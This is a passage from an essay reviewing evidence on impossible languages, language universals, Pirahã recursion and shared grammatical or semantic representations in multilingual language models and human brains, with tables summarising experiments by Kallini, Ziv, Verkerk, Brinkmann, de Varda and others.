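Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues published the best-known human experiment in 2003. They taught German speakers a mix of real and invented rules for Italian or Japanese, with about a dozen people for each language, and scanned their brains as they learned. The invented rules used the same vocabulary as the real ones. One put the negative after the third word, giving the equivalent of "Paolo eats the no pear". Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe associated with grammar, increased as people learned the real rules but not the invented ones. Marco Tettamanti and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2002 with 14 adults and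 an invented vocabulary. Activity in Broca's area was higher in people who did better with the phrase-based rules, but not in those who did better with the other rules.

Futrell and Mahowald point out that Musso's participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately as the real Italian, and at a similar rate. So the scans suggest that the brain treats the two kinds of rule differently, but they don't show that people can't learn the impossible kind. The participants were also adults who had spent their lives using phrase-based rules. An empiricist can say that this experience, rather than UG, had prepared Broca's area for more rules of that kind.

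Christopher was a man with a remarkable gift for languages who could not look after himself and did poorly on many tests of general reasoning. In the early 1990s Neil Smith and colleagues taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, which they had invented. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes this work as one of the earliest attempts to test the idea of impossible languages. Christopher learned Berber quickly, but he never mastered Epun's rule for emphasising a sentence, which was to add an ending to its third word.

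Christopher's failure is what Chomsky's theory predicts if he had an intact language faculty and little else to fall back on. The researchers expected a comparison group of students to work the rule out as a puzzle, but the students failed too. This suggests people don't readily look for counting rules in something they take to be a language. Christopher's failure may therefore have had nothing to do with his unusual mind, and he was only one person. Musso's participants did learn a third-word rule, so people can learn counting rules under some conditions.

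### Shuffled, reversed and hopping English

The 2023 essay cited only one experiment on models, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. In 2020 they trained recurrent networks on text that they had made unnatural in various ways, for instance by reversing part of each sentence or randomly shuffling the vocabulary. The networks still became very accurate at making verbs agree with their subjects. But agreement is only one rule, and a network can eventually reach high accuracy on it even if the language is harder for it to learn than English.

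In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) compared the whole course of learning. They altered the BabyLM corpus in about a dozen ways and trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch five times on each version, with different random starting weights. The table shows most of the alterations applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." The shuffles and reversals move tokens rather than words, and GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

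| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle (a new order for every sentence) | very . He lf books cleans messy he his |
| Fixed shuffle (one order for all sentences of the same length) | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle (one order within each group of three) | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd (every other token, then the rest) | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
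| Partial reversal (after a marker, R) | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| No hop (S marks a singular verb) | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Token hop (S comes four tokens later) | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop (S comes four words later) | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The control for the reversal languages is English with R inserted at the same random places but nothing reversed. The control for the hop languages is the "no hop" language, where the marker comes right after the verb, much like the ending in "cleans".

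The control had the lowest perplexity in every family. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by fixed shuffles and then local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Local shuffles in groups of three and the even-odd language came close to English. The reversed languages were even closer to their control, and the hop languages differed only slightly from theirs.

Perplexity averages over every token, and the hop rule affects only one token per verb, so Kallini and colleagues also measured surprisal at the marker itself. The marker surprised the control model least when it was in the right place. That model was also the most surprised, by comparison, when the marker was missing. The models with hopping markers did learn where to expect them, just less well, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words. (Tokens are the units a model works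 with, so this is a preference that people are unlikely to share.)

They then looked at how the models kept track of singular and plural. They ran each model on a sentence with a singular subject and on the same sentence with a plural one, then copied part of the model's internal activity from the plural run into the singular run. If the model now predicted the plural marker, the copied part must have carried the information about number. In all three hop models, this information was at the subject in the early layers and then moved to the last token before the marker. The counting models developed the same solution as the control model, but later in training.

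Musso's participants seem to have used Broca's area for possible rules but not for impossible ones, whereas GPT-2 handled both in much the same way. If the comparison is fair, it supports the critics better than the perplexities do. But I wouldn't put much weight on it, because measuring how information moves between positions in a network is very different from measuring blood flow in a region of the brain.

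Kallini and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to information locality. In real languages, words that help to predict each other tend to be close together, and models trained to predict the next token seem to do best with text like that. Shuffling moves those words apart, and larger shuffles move them further. *Language Re-generation* (2026) treats locality as a diagnostic for the boundary between possible and impossible languages, but also concludes from earlier work that models' biases overlap only partly with human ones.

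### Other languages, and a failure to replicate

English might be unusual, so in *Anything Goes?* Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) repeated the shuffles and full reversal in 12 languages from four families. They trained the models on translations of the same sentences. In 11 of the languages, the real version had lower perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave very slightly lower perplexity than the real version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In some languages, especially French, Italian and Portuguese, the real version's advantage shrank or stopped being statistically significant later in training.

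The results were less clear across languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier given only the perplexities scored 0.75 at separating real languages from impossible ones, where 1 would be perfect.

In 2025, Tianyang Xu and colleagues trained models on versions of English and Japanese with implausible, but not impossible, word orders. The models learned some of these word orders easily but had difficulty with others. Xu and colleagues warned that noise in the altered text might account for some or all of the difficulty.

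Ziv, Lan and Chemla then applied six alterations to nine languages (Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian) and found no systematic preference. The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give about 27. It had the lower perplexity in eight of the nine languages when they swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when they reversed whole sentences or exchanged the first and third tokens.

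They also found that altering a language made much less difference than switching to another language. Russian, Italian and all their variants were harder for GPT-2 than any variant of the other seven languages.

Reversed sentences may not belong in this count. A fully reversed language still has phrases inside phrases, in mirror image. Ziv and colleagues count it as impossible because it would disrupt the rules for words like "himself". But in earlier work with Roni Katzir on models as proxies, they wrote that full reversal is not considered humanly impossible. Without the reversed sentences, the real language wins 26 out of 45, which is still unremarkable.

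Ziv and colleagues list several differences in set-up that could explain why their result differs from that of Kallini and colleagues. They divided text at the spaces between words instead of using each language's ready-made tokens, trained on Wikipedia, and left out the usual warm-up, in which training begins with small adjustments. They argue that a sound method shouldn't break because of such choices. I agree, but that is a reason to distrust both sets of results. Their reported computing time also suggests that they trained each model only once, whereas Kallini and colleagues used five runs and Yang and colleagues three. With one run per model, a small gap in either direction may be due to chance.

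A small replication has the same weakness. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on two altered versions of English. One reversed every sentence. The other put "NOT" at the beginning of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number, as in "The girl is given cats NOT". These are the final losses for GPT-2 (loss is another measure of prediction error, so lower is better):

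| Training text | English | "NOT" rule | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM corpus | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On the larger corpus, GPT-2 had no more difficulty with the "NOT" rule than with English. The LSTMs showed little difference between any of the languages, so the preference may be specific to transformers. But Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, which they caution rules out formal statistical conclusions.

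### What the perplexities measure

Bowers and Mitchell object that the languages with the largest effects in Kallini and colleagues' experiment prove nothing, because a random shuffle has no structure to learn. The size of the problem is easy to work out. Nine different tokens can come in 9! = 362,880 orders. If all of them are equally likely, shuffling adds up to

$$\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5 \text{ bits}$$

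of uncertainty to the sentence, or about 2 bits per token, which is enough to multiply the perplexity by about four. No learner of any kind could avoid this, so the result says nothing about the biases of GPT-2.

The other alterations in the table are reversible. Each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence of the same length, so the altered sentence is exactly as probable in its language as the original is in English, and an ideal predictor would have the same perplexity on both. If a real model does worse on the altered version, the cause must be how that model learns, which is what the experiment was meant to detect.

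Bowers and Mitchell also object that the fixed shuffles make the model learn many scrambled languages at once, because sentences of five tokens follow one arbitrary order, sentences of six follow another, and so on. Yang and colleagues add that a model reading from left to right can't see how long the sentence will be. The shuffled languages should therefore be hard to learn under any theory.

The relevant evidence therefore comes from the local shuffles, the even-odd language, the reversals and the hops. Bowers and Mitchell say that GPT-2 learned several of these almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the same curves, since the gaps were consistent but often small. Together with Ziv and colleagues' results, these findings show at most that models have more trouble learning languages in which neighbouring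 words have been moved around. This refutes the claim that models learn all impossible languages as easily as real ones, but it doesn't show that they distinguish possible from impossible languages as linguists do.

Average perplexity can also miss a real difficulty. Swapping the first and third tokens leaves the rest of a long sentence unchanged, so a model could predict the beginning of every sentence badly and still have a respectable average. Kallini and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring surprisal at the marker, and a similar test on Ziv and colleagues' languages would be more informative than the learning curves.

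In other cases the altered text is more predictable than the original. Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." The models had lower perplexity on these than on the natural text, probably because the rearrangement imposed one rigid order, while real English has exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". Perplexity was also lower than on the natural text when the noun phrases were all put into the usual English order.

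They therefore ran another test, measuring how often each model preferred sentences in the word order it had been trained on. In all four languages tested, models trained on the unattested orders did this less reliably than models trained on natural text. This looks like a human-like preference, but the test may partly be detecting whether the text had been rearranged at all, because in English and Chinese the models trained on natural text also beat those trained on orders that many languages use.

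Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object more broadly to inferring grammar from probability. (They use "impossible" for an ungrammatical sentence, not for a whole language.) They took sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is merely odd, or "cold laptops", which makes no sense. All eight models they tested assigned high surprisal, meaning low probability, to all three changed endings, and the highest to "cold laptops". High surprisal alone therefore doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. This objection matters less for Kallini and colleagues' comparison, because the English and altered sentences there have the same content.

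### Counting words or finding phrases

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the hop experiment made the wrong comparison. In the control language the marker is next to the verb, and in the word-hop language it is four words away. But linguists have never found it remarkable that related words are often adjacent. What impresses them is that when related words are apart, the rule that connects them always refers to phrases and never to a number of words. To test for that, both languages need a marker at a distance from the verb:

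| Four words after the verb | After the verb's object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

The rule on the left is simple to state but, according to UG, impossible in a human language. The rule on the right puts the marker at varying distances, and a learner can follow it only by knowing where the object ends. If GPT-2 learned the right-hand language more easily, it would share a preference that matters to generative linguists. A preference for nearby words is enough to explain the result of the original experiment.

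This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the positive results, though Hunter claims only that the experiment does not address the question, not that models would fail a better one. He also accepts that people may learn a simple counting rule with some other mental faculty, so a model needn't fail completely at counting to resemble them. A better experiment would also be difficult in practice. Software would have to find the end of the object in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about some of the cases. The experimenter would also have to match the average distance between verb and marker in the two languages, or locality could again decide the result.

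### Comparing models with people

Even perfect experiments on models wouldn't settle the comparison, because the evidence about humans is limited. Critics fault models for learning impossible languages too easily, but the brain studies didn't find that people learned impossible rules less well. The claim that humans can't acquire such languages rests mainly on the facts that none has been found and that children don't make certain mistakes. Leivada and colleagues, who are sceptical of the models, concede that there is no solid evidence of exactly what humans cannot learn, or why.

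Better evidence will be hard to get. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Adults can learn small artificial languages in a laboratory, but they already know a language, which can affect the results. The historical record is also imperfect evidence, because migration and contact have helped determine which languages survive.

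Their proposal is to use models to make up for some of this, in four phases:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages, including impossible ones that differ only slightly from real ones.
2. Train models on matched pairs of them.
3. Work out which biases explain the models' successes and failures, and state explicitly how each might correspond to something in people.
4. Change the models so that they separate the two kinds of language better, then go back to the second phase.

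For the fourth phase, they suggest reducing a model's memory. Current models can in effect recall a long stretch of text perfectly, and people can't. A model that forgot more would have to rely on nearby words, which might bring its preferences closer to people's. Leivada and colleagues ask why a learner that doesn't forget should prefer locality, since locality in human languages is usually explained by people forgetting the first of two related words before they reach the second. Reducing the model's memory also responds to this question.

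On this approach, when a model learns an impossible language, researchers should try to explain why rather than give up on models. Futrell and Mahowald agree, and add that linguists can learn about useful biases from a model that doesn't share all of humans' biases. That is reasonable if models are tools. But it doesn't help anyone who, like Piantadosi, wants models to be theories of human language, because such a theory should explain why some languages don't exist.

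A weak preference in learning might partly explain which kinds of language exist. In their work on proxies, Ziv and colleagues point out that cultural transmission can amplify small differences in ease of learning over generations, as in Kirby's simulations. They think a language model's learning curves should be used in such a simulation, but leave building one for future work. They also warn that ease of learning is weak evidence that a language will exist, since an easily learned language might still be missing because it is hard to communicate with.

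In the programme's first phase, linguists label languages as possible or impossible, partly on the basis of UG, and in the fourth, researchers adjust models until they agree with those labels. The danger is that success would show only that some learner can make this distinction, not that children make it in the same way. Kallini and Potts acknowledge that the programme depends on the proposed links between models and people. The link for memory, at least, is clear enough to test. A model that forgets earlier words should prefer nearby words even more strongly. But Hunter's pairs require a learner that prefers rules based on phrases to rules based on counting when the distances are equal, and forgetting alone doesn't guarantee that.

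## Do all languages share a common structure?

Linguists decide which languages to call impossible partly by looking at what actual languages have in common. They disagree about how much that is, and often about what kind of universal they are looking for:

| Kind of universal | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All spoken languages have vowels and consonants | Many unrelated languages have the property and none lacks it | One clear exception |
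| Statistical | Languages that put the verb last usually have postpositions | Unrelated languages combine the two more often than chance predicts | Common ancestry or borrowing explains the pattern |
| Underlying (Chomsky's) | Every speaker builds sentences by Merge | Facts about acquisition and interpretation that rival theories explain less well | People acquire, in the normal way, a language that the theory excludes |

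Absolute universals are very hard to establish, though a single exception refutes one. Suppose that one possible language in a hundred lacks some property. The probability that 100 unrelated languages all have it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a linguist who found no exception among them might well be looking at a strong tendency rather than a universal. With 300 unrelated languages, the probability is still about 5%. Piantadosi and Gibson argued in 2014 that there are rarely enough independent languages to establish an absolute universal this way.

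Language surveys are even weaker evidence about Chomsky's universals. A property might appear in every language because it is useful, or because all languages descend from one that had it. Universal grammar could also permit a structure that many communities never use.

### Greenberg's word orders

Joseph Greenberg began the modern study of these patterns in 1963 with a sample of 30 languages. He found that languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, nearly always have postpositions ("Tokyo from"), while languages that put the verb first always have prepositions. He proposed 45 universals, many in the form "if a language has X, it has Y". For instance, if a language has a dual (a form for exactly two things), it also has a plural.

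Linguists later described Yagua, a language of Peru, as putting the verb first and using postpositions. One such language refutes the absolute version of Greenberg's claim, that verb-first languages always have prepositions, but it hardly affects the weaker version, that they usually do.

The head parameter was meant to derive Greenberg's word-order correlations from UG. But Chomsky now assigns word order to externalisation, and many generative linguists think that UG need not explain statistical tendencies at all. So the correlations once looked like good evidence for UG but have become largely irrelevant to it.

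### "The myth of language universals"

In "The Myth of Language Universals" (2009), Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued against absolute universals, features that every language shares. They offered exceptions to most of the supposed universals they listed. Some languages seem to have no separate class of adjectives, for example, and sign languages have no speech sounds. They also questioned whether all languages group words into phrases. They quoted a line of Virgil in which the Latin words come in the order "last of-Cumae has-come now of-song age", meaning that the last age of the Cumaean song has now come. "Last" belongs with "age", and "of Cumae" with "song", but only the word endings show it.

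Robert Freidin, David Pesetsky and Luigi Rizzi replied that Evans and Levinson were looking at the surface of languages, while generative universals concern a deeper level of analysis. On this view, Virgil's sentence could have ordinary phrases whose parts have moved. That may be right, but without independent evidence for the movement, a linguist could explain away any exception this way.

Mark Baker's reply was better, because it included an abstract universal that languages could violate. He proposed that a verb always combines with the noun for the thing acted on before the noun for the actor. Some languages build nouns into verbs, much as English does in "truck-driving". If Baker is right, the built-in noun should name the thing acted on, as "truck" does, and not the actor. Pinker and Jackendoff objected instead that Evans and Levinson exaggerated diversity by comparing languages only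 with each other and not with all the languages one could invent.

### Testing 191 universals

The largest test of Greenberg's kind of universal is *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, by Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025). They took an archive of over 2,000 proposed universals, turned the testable ones into 191 statements of the form "if X, then Y", and checked them against Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages.

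The main difficulty is that languages are not independent. If a language with the verb last and postpositions split into 40 daughter languages that kept both features, a simple count would find 40 languages that fit Greenberg's claim, although the features had come together only once. Neighbouring languages also borrow from each other. When Verkerk and colleagues ignored this, the data supported 174 of the 191 universals. When they took ancestry and geography into account, fewer than half survived. They then tested whether the two features in each surviving universal had tended to change together as languages evolved, and 60 passed:

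| Type of universal | Tested | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer feature implies a more common one | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order: one order implies another | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order: an order goes with some other kind of feature | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 24 | 4 (17%) |

Greenberg's claim about postpositions held up very well, as did the claim that a language with case endings on nouns also has them on some pronouns. Sweeping claims held up badly, including another of Greenberg's, that a language with only suffixes has postpositions. Surprisingly, universals first proposed from small or mostly Eurasian samples were no less likely to hold up than others.

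In 2011 Michael Dunn and colleagues argued that word-order correlations are specific to particular language families. But Verkerk and colleagues found that the well-supported combinations arose repeatedly in different families and regions. In the hierarchical and narrow word-order groups, languages also moved into the predicted combination faster than out of it. This is good evidence that something pushes languages in the same direction, though some correlations are much stronger than others, so families may still differ.

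Verkerk and colleagues say that their analyses can't identify what pushes languages toward these patterns. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of them work, goes further and treats such patterns as good evidence of biases in how people process and learn language. But some correlations could arise without any preference for matching word orders, because prepositions often develop from verbs. If speakers put verbs before their objects, and a word for "give" gradually comes to mean "for", then "give John" becomes "for John" and the language has gained a preposition.

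### Pirahã

Daniel Everett, a linguist who first lived with the Pirahã of the Amazon as a missionary, reported in 2005 that their language has no clauses inside clauses and that its sentences therefore have a maximum length. He attributed this to a cultural preference for talking about immediate experience. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch had illustrated recursion with "Mary thinks that ...", which can make any sentence longer, so Everett had some reason to think he had found a counterexample.

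Andrew Nevins, David Pesetsky and Cilene Rodrigues disputed Everett's facts, partly by citing his own earlier description of Pirahã, which included embedded clauses. They also noted that German restricts stacked possessors in a way similar to the restriction he reported in Pirahã. And they argued that he was using the wrong sense of recursion, and that the relevant one was whether Merge could apply to its own output. If it couldn't in Pirahã, no sentence in the language would have more than two words, but many do.

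Futrell, Stearns and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã*, examined 17 stories containing 1,149 sentences. (Everett was one of the authors.) They found no unambiguous case of a sentence inside a sentence, or of a noun phrase inside a noun phrase. To judge how surprising this is, one can use the rates they give for English telephone conversations:

| Construction | Expected at the English rate | Found in Pirahã |
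|---|---|---|
| Nested possessors ("John's mother's father") | 2 | None clear, one doubtful |
| Nouns joined by "or" | 13 | None |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 31 | Five possible |

The absence of stacked possessors is weak evidence, because even if Pirahã speakers stacked them as often as English speakers do, there would be about a 16% chance of finding none in a corpus this size. The shortage of "and" and "or" is harder to explain by chance, but stories told in the Amazon may differ from phone conversations in America in many ways besides grammar.

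Some examples are ambiguous. In one story, a speaker says something like "me, the foreign woman was there" and then "began dreaming". This could be one sentence, "I began dreaming that the foreign woman was there", or two. Pirahã speakers leave out about 22% of subjects, so "began dreaming" can be a sentence by itself. The corpus follows Everett's judgment about where sentences end and has 1,149 sentences, compared with 745 in the original transcriptions. Someone who divides a text into shorter sentences will find fewer sentences inside other sentences.

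Uli Sauerland argued that the suffix *-sai* marks an embedded clause when speakers pronounce it with a high tone. Futrell and colleagues found nine examples with the high tone and 262 with the low one. They also say that the suffix often appears where embedding is implausible. But recordings exist for only two of the stories, so nobody can check most of the tones. Futrell and colleagues call all their findings tentative.

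Even if Everett is right about Pirahã, that wouldn't rule out Merge, because the simple grammar that Futrell and colleagues wrote for the corpus still puts possessors inside noun phrases and noun phrases inside sentences. A better test of UG would be whether a Pirahã child raised among Portuguese speakers has trouble with embedded clauses, which neither side expects.

Under this defence, any three-word sentence demonstrates recursion, so recursion is universal more or less by definition, and fieldwork can't provide evidence for or against it. A long sentence doesn't prove that its speaker used Merge, since a fixed template with slots for a subject, a place, an object and a verb can also produce one.

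### Keeping related words close

Efficiency theorists explain universals by the demands of communication. People want to be understood without too much effort, and languages change to suit them. One measure of effort is dependency length, the distance between linked words, which Gibson uses to explain head direction without a parameter. Take "Children slept in small tents" and rearrange it, counting adjacent words as one place apart:

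| Order | children–slept | slept–in | in–tents | small–tents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children slept in small tents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Children slept small tents in | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Children small tents in slept | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Children in small tents slept | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

When the verb comes early, a preposition gives the shorter total. When the verb comes last, a postposition does. This is Greenberg's correlation.

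In 2015 Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson tested whether people keep dependencies short. They compared sentences from texts in 37 languages, whose dependencies linguists had marked, with random reorderings that kept the same dependencies. The real sentences had shorter dependencies in every language. Many of the languages were European, which limited the sample's variety, but it also included Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The effect was weaker in those three.

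Dependency length can't be the only pressure on word order. In the table, the best order with the verb last has a dependency length of 7 and the best with the verb in the middle has 5, yet languages with the verb last are at least as common. Speakers also have to balance helping listeners against saving effort. Spanish speakers put *a* before an object that is a definite person, which helps listeners because people are often subjects, but they save effort by leaving it out before most other objects. A theory with enough competing pressures could fit almost any language, so it matters that researchers can measure dependency length independently of the patterns it is supposed to explain.

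A minimalist can accept all of this as an account of externalisation. Short dependencies explain how speakers arrange related words, but not why the words form a hierarchy.

### One grammar or many inside a model?

Language models provide another way to look for common structure, because a single model can learn dozens of languages. The model could store a separate grammar for each language, or reuse parts of one language's grammar for others.

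Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared parts in two models with 8 billion weights. Llama-3-8B learned mostly from English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. The experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break up the activity in the model's middle layer into features, each of which ideally responds to one thing, such as plural nouns.
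2. For each language, they trained classifiers to tell from the model's activity whether a sentence contained, for example, a plural or a past tense.
3. They found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier, and compared the lists across languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which is about how much two lists of 32 features overlap if they share 21. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the classifiers for Llama fell to 61% accuracy, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%.

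The researchers also turned single features up or down while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a verb's tense or a noun's number without changing anything else, so the model uses at least some of the features when it writes. But they had to push the features well beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. The autoencoder had learned its features from mostly English text. It reconstructed the model's activity in other languages well, but it may have missed features peculiar to Turkish or Hebrew, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

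Anthropic's researchers reported a similar finding about meaning in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the computation that seemed multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. English had some special status, since the shared features for "large" were more directly connected to English words. According to Anthropic, larger models share more of their features between languages.

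*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages to test whether models share features across languages only because they learn everything through English. Shared features developed even when the mixture contained no English, or when no language dominated it.

### Twenty-one languages in the brain

On 23 November 2026, *Nature Neuroscience* published a study that used multilingual language models to compare the brains of people who speak different languages. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) had presented the method and main results a year earlier. In the first part, speakers of 12 languages listened to a short passage in their native language in a brain scanner. The researchers gave the same passages to 20 multilingual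 models and recorded the numbers each model used to represent the words. They then used data from 11 of the languages to fit a formula that predicted activity in the language network (the brain areas that respond to words and sentences) from those numbers, and applied it to the twelfth.

The predictions were better than chance, even for languages from a different family. In the second part of the study, formulas fitted to existing data, some of it from people reading English, also worked for new participants listening to nine other languages. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) quotes Evelina Fedorenko, the study's senior author, as saying that there is "something fundamentally similar in how the brain communicates".

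The similarity seems to be mainly in meaning. The formulas transferred best when they came from models that represented a sentence and its translation similarly. De Varda and colleagues found no evidence that the formulas transferred better between languages with similar syntax or sounds, and word length and frequency didn't explain the results either.

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist, found an early draft from April 2025 compelling but raised several problems in his *Open reviews* (2025). The researchers located each person's language network with an English test, which might favour areas that treat languages alike. They averaged the whole network into one signal, so differences between its parts would disappear. They also excluded many participants whose responses didn't match those of others who heard the same language. These criticisms of the draft affect how much the languages share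 more than whether they share anything.

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) also found that separate models trained on entirely different languages came to represent meaning in similar ways, especially in their middle layers. Formulas fitted to listeners in one language again worked for people who heard the same story in another. The Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that English-Chinese bilinguals represent meaning in largely the same way when they read either language, with systematic differences in the finer detail.

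The training data can make languages look more or less alike. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared models on scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. A score of 1 would be as good as the noise in the scans allows:

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (about 90% English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
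| Baichuan2-7B (about 55% Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA and Baichuan have the same design and size, so the difference must come largely from their training data. (According to the abstract, Baichuan did worst on English, but the scores for French are lower.) Someone who tested only LLaMA might have concluded that Chinese brains work less like language models.

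Guo and colleagues also found that predictions got worse as the grammatical distance between languages increased, and that the decline was 2.3 times as steep in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. If this holds up, speakers' brains differ most in how they handle grammar. But three languages are far too few to be confident, and each group was scanned at a different institution.

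### Shared grammar without an innate grammar

The brain study does not support UG. Meaning is apparently what transferred between languages, and people who live in the same world have similar things to talk about whether or not they inherit a grammar. Chomsky's theory does not imply that speakers of Korean and Spanish will have similar brain responses to a story, and such responses are possible without UG.

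The grammatical features in Brinkmann and colleagues' models are more relevant, particularly the one for gender. Gender depends only partly on meaning. The same object can be masculine in one language and feminine in another, so a model can't just copy a noun's gender from one language to another. Yet a transformer with no built-in category of gender developed a gender feature that it used in 15 languages. If brain researchers found a similar category in speakers of unrelated languages, they couldn't assume it was innate, because a fairly general learner can acquire one from text.

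This doesn't show that people arrive at it that way. A model that learns many languages at once can save space by reusing features, whereas most children learn only one or two languages and can't reuse features from languages they don't know. The test is also somewhat circular, because the classifiers learned from texts in which linguists had labelled all the languages with the same set of categories. Those labels didn't guarantee that the experiment would find shared features, but they limited it to categories linguists had already decided to compare. Evans and Levinson would object that "plural" or "past tense" in one language may correspond only roughly to the category of that name in another.

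A better test would be to train separate models on unrelated languages, with no text in common. If each model developed the same abstract category, reuse could not explain it. Zada and colleagues found this kind of convergence for meaning. For grammar, the most interesting result would be a category that speakers of unrelated languages share but that such models fail to develop, even with plenty of text. That would suggest that people bring something to language that a transformer lacks, though further evidence would be needed to show that this was specific to language.

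## What it means to say that language enables thought

On Chomsky's view, what people bring to language also enables them to think as no other animal does. Other writers mean quite different things when they say that language enables thought. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, sort the claims by four questions:

- Scope: does all thought depend on language, or only some kinds?
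- Strength: is language necessary for that thinking, or does it just make it quicker or more accurate?
- Timing: does language matter while a child's mind develops, or in adults as well?
- What does the work: syntax, words, or the features of one particular language?

The answers determine what counts as evidence. Someone might hold, for instance, that children need number words to grasp exact quantities but can later do without them. An adult who has lost all language and can still do arithmetic would not contradict that claim.

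### Who claims what

The philosopher Donald Davidson made one of the broadest claims, that a creature without language has no thoughts at all. He argued that having beliefs requires the concept of a belief, which comes only from interpreting what others say. Few people who study animals accept this.

René Descartes claimed that language is evidence of thought, though he is sometimes grouped with those who claim that language enables it. In a 1637 passage quoted in *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2025), he proposed a test for telling a person from a machine built to look like one. He thought the machine might utter words when someone touched it, but could never arrange words into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said. *What Kinds of Creatures Are We?* (Chomsky, 2013) compares similar tests by a follower of Descartes to litmus paper, which detects acid but doesn't make anything acidic.

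Benjamin Lee Whorf, a linguist who inspected buildings for a fire insurance company, thought that each language guides its speakers' habits of thought. He noticed that workers were careful around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which contain explosive vapour. He blamed the word "empty", which suggests that there is nothing to worry about. (The vapour is also invisible, so people with no such word might make the same mistake.)

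The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky focused on how children use speech. In his account, they first talk with adults, then talk aloud to themselves while working on a problem, and finally talk to themselves silently. This is how they learn to direct their own attention and plans as adults once did for them. Modern research on inner speech mostly supports a milder version of this view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists benefits for attention, memory and switching between tasks, which suggests that inner speech helps with these things but not that it is necessary for them.

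The philosopher Peter Carruthers starts from the idea that the mind contains separate systems for different subjects. One might track the shape of a room and another might track colours. Carruthers thinks the mind uses sentences of natural language, such as "It's to the left of the blue wall", to combine information from both. Daniel Dennett went further in 1996, speculating that language changes a mind so much that perhaps we shouldn't use the word "mind" for both minds with language and those without it.

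| | Which thought | Role of language | When | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | All of it | Necessary | Always | Interpreting other speakers |
| Descartes | Reason in general | Evidence of it | – | Flexible conversation |
| Chomsky | The unbounded thought special to humans | Generates it | Always | Syntax, with word-like concepts |
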